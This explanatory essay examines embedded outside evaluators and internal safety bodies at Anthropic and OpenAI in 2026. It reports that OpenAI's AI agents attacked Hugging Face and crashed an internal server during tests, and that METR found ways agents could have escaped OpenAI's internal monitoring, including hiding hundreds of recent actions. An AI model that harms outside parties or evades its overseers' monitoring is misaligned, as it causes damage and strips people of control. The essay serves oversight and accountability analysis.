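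Alongside this work, evaluators continued to run tests tied to model launches. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on pre-deployment access. Apollo Research compared the model with its pre-release checkpoints, looking for deception and sabotage. Its *Scheming research* dates this assessment to July.

### Working inside the companies

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that nobody could have caught the problem by testing a final checkpoint, because it arose much earlier in development.

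In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

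Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

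METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August. By the end of October, its staff had worked there for eleven weeks, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and had held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

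OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Further terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

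| Evaluator and company | Duration and scope | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | METR, Bot Mutiny |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six staff, on whether models subvert their developers' control | Confidential information, though not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz |
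| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Publish which requests OpenAI refused, and take disputes to executives and the Safety and Security Committee | Transluce |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information, with possible delay | Set its own priorities within that run | OpenAI, Mowshowitz |
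| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Confidential information, with possible delay | Publish findings as the work progresses | OpenAI, Mowshowitz |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another test of those monitors.

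Transluce's terms leave many decisions to OpenAI, which must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will read chains of thought from at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish what it finds there. In that respect, little has changed since the 2025 contracts. The complete findings will go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the unpublished part will at least reach people outside the company's management.

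Apollo Research can repeat what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumour, but it lets the company decide whether some of the most useful evidence appears.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilot

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but several safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before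 the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might show what employees worry about.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of assessors, but thought it looked like a retreat because OpenAI had presented it as meeting its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

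OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But the pilot compares well in labour. If Apollo Research's six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The pilot will also look more like a first step than a retreat if Transluce and OpenAI follow it with broader and deeper access in early 2027, as they intend, though they have not settled the details.

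### Access without authority

These evaluators can publish a warning, which might lead a company to delay a model, but only the company has formal authority to stop a release. Transluce comes closest to being able to bypass the leadership, because it can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release if it agrees with Transluce.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A financial auditor with such ties might have to withdraw.

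This argument shows that METR cannot do a regulator's job, but access can still be useful because a regulator or a board can act only on what somebody has found out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a middle position, describing embedded evaluations as a good first step that may have little effect if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

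OpenAI named both the American and the British government institutes among those that worked with it on o3, and described work with them again in November 2025. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British one the AI Security Institute. In the November account, OpenAI described this work separately from the assessments under contract and gave no durations or publication terms for it, so the account does not show whether either institute's access widened or narrowed between the two releases.

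The institutes also rely on some of the same outside experts as the companies. By 2024 the British institute had hired Apollo Research to build tests for deception, and METR lists the institute as a partner. A mistake in Apollo's or METR's methods could therefore affect a government's view of a model as well as the company's.

### What widened the access

Some of the timing is consistent with evaluators having earned their access through earlier results. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested the company's monitors from the inside before the longer stay began in August. Apollo Research describes its pilot as building on earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent deception.

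But the largest changes reached several organisations within a few weeks, which suggests a common cause. Anthropic tied its October announcement to its September pledge and to the White House Accord. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, so rivalry probably played a part too, and NPR connects his pledge with the alarm over the Hugging Face attack. These causes came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed. Anthropic's pledge cannot explain why METR's stay there began a month earlier, when the attack was already public, though it may explain why the access later became broader.

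Even if the evaluators had judged differently, both companies would probably have given some outside evaluator access in the autumn of 2026, because they had promised to. The evaluators' records more plausibly affected which evaluators the companies chose. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and few organisations had tested frontier models for as long as METR.

The choice of Goodfire may have had more to do with its usefulness to OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

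Companies can also judge an evaluator by how well it keeps secrets, which is much easier to observe than whether its warnings are right. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR's record in this respect was good but not perfect. At the end of August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic announced the wider access six weeks later. The frank disclosure may have helped, or the incidents may have been too minor to affect the decision.

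### Whether criticism costs access

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's dealings with Anthropic are a partial test of whether this happens, because METR criticised the company several times while METR's access was growing.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that does AI research. It found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because the company relied on a survey of its staff that was too small and too coarse to reveal much. Three months later, METR staff began working inside the company.

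METR published its next criticism, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the new access. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Older terms still applied to this review and let Anthropic veto it or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

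On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make this second point only because it had read the private version of the report. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

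OpenAI also kept working with METR after unwelcome findings. On 22 October, METR reported several ways in which AI agents could have escaped OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which would have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions. It estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards in use, but METR has not checked this claim. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced the new agreement with METR.

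So METR has not visibly lost access at either company because of its criticism. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because METR's overall verdicts on Anthropic were reassuring even when it faulted the reasoning. Both companies had also just made public promises, and dropping the best-known evaluator that autumn would have embarrassed them. METR may have softened other criticisms before anyone outside saw them, which is the self-censorship Aghion and Tirole warned about. A harder test would come if METR found, a week before launch, that a model was too dangerous to release. It is too early to know whether the November reports will affect what METR sees next year.

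METR could show its readers less in November. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions were not necessarily a response to criticism, since the October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's risk report, while the November team had seen internal data on the company's research, which would be much more valuable to a rival.

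Deeper access may therefore leave outsiders less able to judge the evaluator. They could read METR's whole argument in October, but in November they learned its conclusions and that important evidence had been left out, and could not check whether METR had interpreted that evidence well. Anthropic's leaders could check, so METR can build a track record with the company more easily than with the public.

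## Safety committees, trusts and officers inside AI companies

Unlike outside evaluators, some of the AI companies' own committees and officers can stop a release, at least on paper. Outsiders know less about their work, because most of it is confidential and much of what is public came out in a lawsuit.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the most capable models before either company deployed them.

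In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved any OpenAI model. It later conceded that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4, which the board had approved only afterwards.

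Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was asked about the board in May 2026 at the trial of Musk v. Altman. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, Piedmont Exedra reported, but her point about precedent agrees with the theory. Leaders gain little by skipping a review when little is at stake, so if they skip it anyway, they probably don't value the arrangement much. A more innocent explanation is that the people running the test didn't realise it needed approval.

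Leaders can also avoid a review by deciding that none is required. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her a new model did not need to go before the safety board, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports that she said he was at times deceptive. Murati was not a neutral observer, since she briefly replaced Altman when OpenAI's board removed him in 2023. But if she is right, the model would have bypassed the safety board without anyone having to overrule it.

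It is unclear what the Deployment Safety Board still decides.

### The teams that OpenAI closed

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team had no power over releases, so its standing came mainly from that promise and its leaders' seniority. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder and sat on the board.

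Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%. In October 2024 the company also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving.

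The promise of computing power was a relational contract, since the team could not have sued for it. If Fortune's sources were right, the company broke its promise within a year. Nothing suggests that the team had wasted the computing power it did get. A more likely reason is that Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and Altman had returned within days.

In Li and colleagues' model, the agent's threat to leave makes the principal keep her promises. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, and the company kept releasing models. OpenAI could evidently do without the team, just as the principal in Lipnowski and Ramos's model can do without the agent.

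### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after its Superalignment team closed. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, led the committee at first, and OpenAI said the board wanted its recommendations within 90 days. The committee gained the authority to delay releases in September 2024, by which time it had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

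That change followed the committee's own review of the company's safety processes. The review may have impressed the board, but the board also had reasons to act however well the committee had done its work, because a safety committee that included the chief executive looked weak after the departures that spring.

The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general put in writing the committee's power to halt a release and specified that the committee would receive a contractual right of approval. They also let the committee's chair observe meetings of the company's board. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what stockholders would gain.

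If Kolter is right that the committee already had its main powers, the agreements mainly made it harder for the board to take them away. The board could previously have reversed its own decision, but it would now have to answer to two attorneys general for doing so.

Only a few of the committee's decisions are known. Kolter testified about two formal requests for a delay, but his testimony did not make public which models they concerned or why the committee wanted more time. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he added that "in many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had ended up delaying the model. These informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's influence than the formal ones, because a company that holds a launch until the committee has its data is treating the review as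 something it has to pass. But the data may also have been late and the launch going to slip anyway.

In the interview that Fortune carried, Kolter said the committee could "request delays", although the agreements let it require them. The wording may mean nothing, because a committee with a veto would normally ask first, but it would matter if the leaders had ever refused a request.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised a different question about whether the committee's authority covers the decisions that matter most. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private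 Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

None of those decisions was about a release. A committee that reviews models just before launch could have wide discretion over releases but no say in how the company tests them. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so it is unclear whether it needed the committee's approval to restart its largest training run on 28 August.

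Taylor, who now chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so his words may not reflect how he sees the committee. But they are hard to reconcile with agreements that give the nonprofit final authority over safety.

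OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group could also lose authority, depending on which safety framework the company follows. The Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer Frontier Governance Framework, which carries legal penalties, does not assign the group that responsibility, according to Not For Private Gain. The group keeps it for now because the older framework is still in force.

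### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. In a 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company committed to keeping the post and to letting staff report violations anonymously.

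The chief executive and the officer now jointly make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for development or deployment can go ahead, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. Sharma, who helps write international AI standards, asks how the company would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the trust. The same question applies to disagreements between the chief executive and the officer. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive prevails.

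No disagreement between Anthropic's responsible scaling officer and its chief executive has become public. Disagreements may be rare, because in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who took over from another co-founder. A promise to defer to an officer is easy to keep when he wants nearly the same thing as the chief executive. But such an officer will also rarely object, so a long record of agreement is weak evidence of what would happen if he did.

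### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's other safeguard is a trust that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public interest against profit, but doesn't make them answer to the public. In 2023 the company therefore created the trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special class of stock that carries this power.

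The number of directors that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect grew on a timetable and at milestones the company had set in advance. The founding terms would let the trust elect a majority by 2027, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trust would have gained those seats whether its first choices turned out well or badly, so it did not earn them. A timetable has an advantage over a promise to reward good judgment, because the company can't later decide that the judgment was not good enough.

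By October 2026 the trust could elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of those four seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The three directors the trust had elected therefore could not outvote the other three if Amodei opposed them. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

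Almost all the known decisions of Anthropic's trust are appointments. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL, 2026) lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who both hold board seats that the trust fills. The trust also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which the company plans to publish every year (Anthropic, 2026).

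The 2026 version of the scaling policy gave the trust a direct say in some decisions about models for the first time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the board and the trust must both approve if Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model would add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. About eight months after that version appeared, Sharma wrote that this condition applies when the decision relies "heavily" on that argument. If the descriptions differ because the policy changed, the trust's say has already narrowed. Either way, the people who write the risk report have considerable influence over whether the trust gets a vote, because they choose the argument.

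The trustees may also find it hard to disagree with the company on technical matters. In late October they were a global health executive, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who had just joined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the trustees depend on the company for information, as OpenAI's part-time committee does, they may have little real authority.

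### Who can change the trust's powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust under the founding documents. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, partly to reflect the company's growing experience. The founders thus expected to learn whether the trust deserved protection, but they fixed the schedule in advance.

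*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the suspicion that the trust had no real authority. It argued that outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not disclosed how large a majority of investors was needed to abolish the trust's power. If a few big investors were enough, they could abolish that power as soon as the trust used it. On 22 October 2026, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German translation, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

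Four days later Anthropic filed to go public and published the trust agreement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust keeps its right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders get a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and employees get a separate class of stock with votes only on limited matters. The trust's power has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to override that power if the employees join them.

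This makes insiders, rather than outside investors, the danger to the trust. Public shareholders can't abolish its power by themselves, however much a delay costs them. The founders, whose plans the trust is supposed to check, need the support of their staff to do so. Many employees presumably joined because they care about safety, and they might refuse to weaken the trust during a dispute over a dangerous model. But they also own stock, and they might side with founders they admire.

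The founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. If so, the trust would gain the most authority when founders leave. KSL reports that the filing also provides for the trust's own stock to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

Outsiders would find it hard to defend the trust in court. According to Sharma, stockholders can enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that share until the case ends. If two thirds of the company's shares carry votes, such a stake would be worth about $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement too, but if the trustees gave in to pressure from the other two,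 only a very large investor could go to court.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Training would start in January, and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued.

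A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that its leaders were willing to accept some disadvantage from slowing down alone. The delay is about half as long as the 90-day delay Sharma thinks boards should budget for before approving a launch.

Amodei presented the delay as the company's decision. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on plans for developing a model. The delay is therefore poor evidence that a safety body can make Anthropic wait, because the principal chose to wait. The officer, the trust or the safety staff may well have persuaded Amodei, but an outsider would need evidence that they recommended the delay before the leaders favoured it to count this as their influence.

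### Overruling a body, and getting caught

| Body | Could leaders overrule or avoid it? | What would it cost them? | Would outsiders know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Yes, by skipping the review | Apparently little, judging by the test in India | Only through former staff, years later |
| OpenAI's closed teams | Yes | Some senior researchers and bad publicity | Yes, once people had resigned |
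| Safety and Security Committee | Not over a release, if the contract matches the agreements | A breach of contract and a dispute with two attorneys general | Perhaps not for a long time |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Possibly a co-founder's resignation | Only if someone spoke up |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, if the founders and employees agree | The effort of winning over the staff | Probably, if they changed its powers by a vote |

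The consequences listed in the table are estimates, and most of them depend on the last column. An attorney general can't object to a breach that nobody reports. OpenAI's leaders might still lose the committee's honest advice over a breach the public never heard of, because the committee's members would know about it. Anthropic's employees could likewise hold their leaders to a promise if they found out it had been broken.

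Leaders can also get around a body without overruling it. They can brief it late or leave it without staff, which Not For Private Gain suggests may have happened at OpenAI. They can also define a decision so that it falls outside the body's remit. These methods seldom leave anything that looks like a breach, so leaders risk little by using them.

### What it means if a body has never blocked a release

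Anthropic's trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer are not known to have blocked any release, and OpenAI's committee is known only to have asked for delays. The companies may follow these bodies' advice early, with leaders not submitting plans they know would be rejected, so that the veto works without being used. Or the bodies may have no real authority and approve what the leaders have already decided.

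The number of blocked releases barely helps to distinguish between these readings. Suppose a body with real authority would still have to block one release in 50, and a body without it would never block any. Ten releases without a block would then lower the odds that the body has real authority by only about 18%.

A record of how plans changed would be far more informative. Suppose the company writes down its plan for each release, including the date and the safeguards, before the body comments. Suppose also that the company later makes a costly change to the plan in half of all releases if the body has real authority, and in 10% of them, for its own reasons, if the body has none. Five such changes in ten releases would then multiply the odds that the body has real authority by about 165. These rates are made up, but the difference between them is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend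 much on their exact values.

Changes to a company's plan are evidence of a committee's influence only if leaders had to give up something significant, because they will accept minor changes from anybody. A committee that always asks for another paragraph in the safety report, and always gets it, hasn't shown that it has influence. The first plan also has to reflect what leaders actually intended. Leaders who wanted to make their committee look influential could start with a reckless plan and let the committee talk them out of it. And if leaders already anticipate the committee's objections when they write the first plan, the record will understate its influence. Early drafts and internal messages would help with both problems, though a company is unlikely to show them to anyone except an embedded evaluator or a court.

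Refused requests are also useful evidence. If the committee asked for four weeks and got two, the company's reasons for the difference would show where the committee's discretion ends. If the company's leaders have never refused a request, members' notes on requests they considered but dropped could show whether the committee censors itself.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the first annual report that the attorneys general require, when and how the committee has used its authority. For each of the two formal delays, the most useful details would be the planned launch date, what the committee asked for, and what the company changed before releasing the model.
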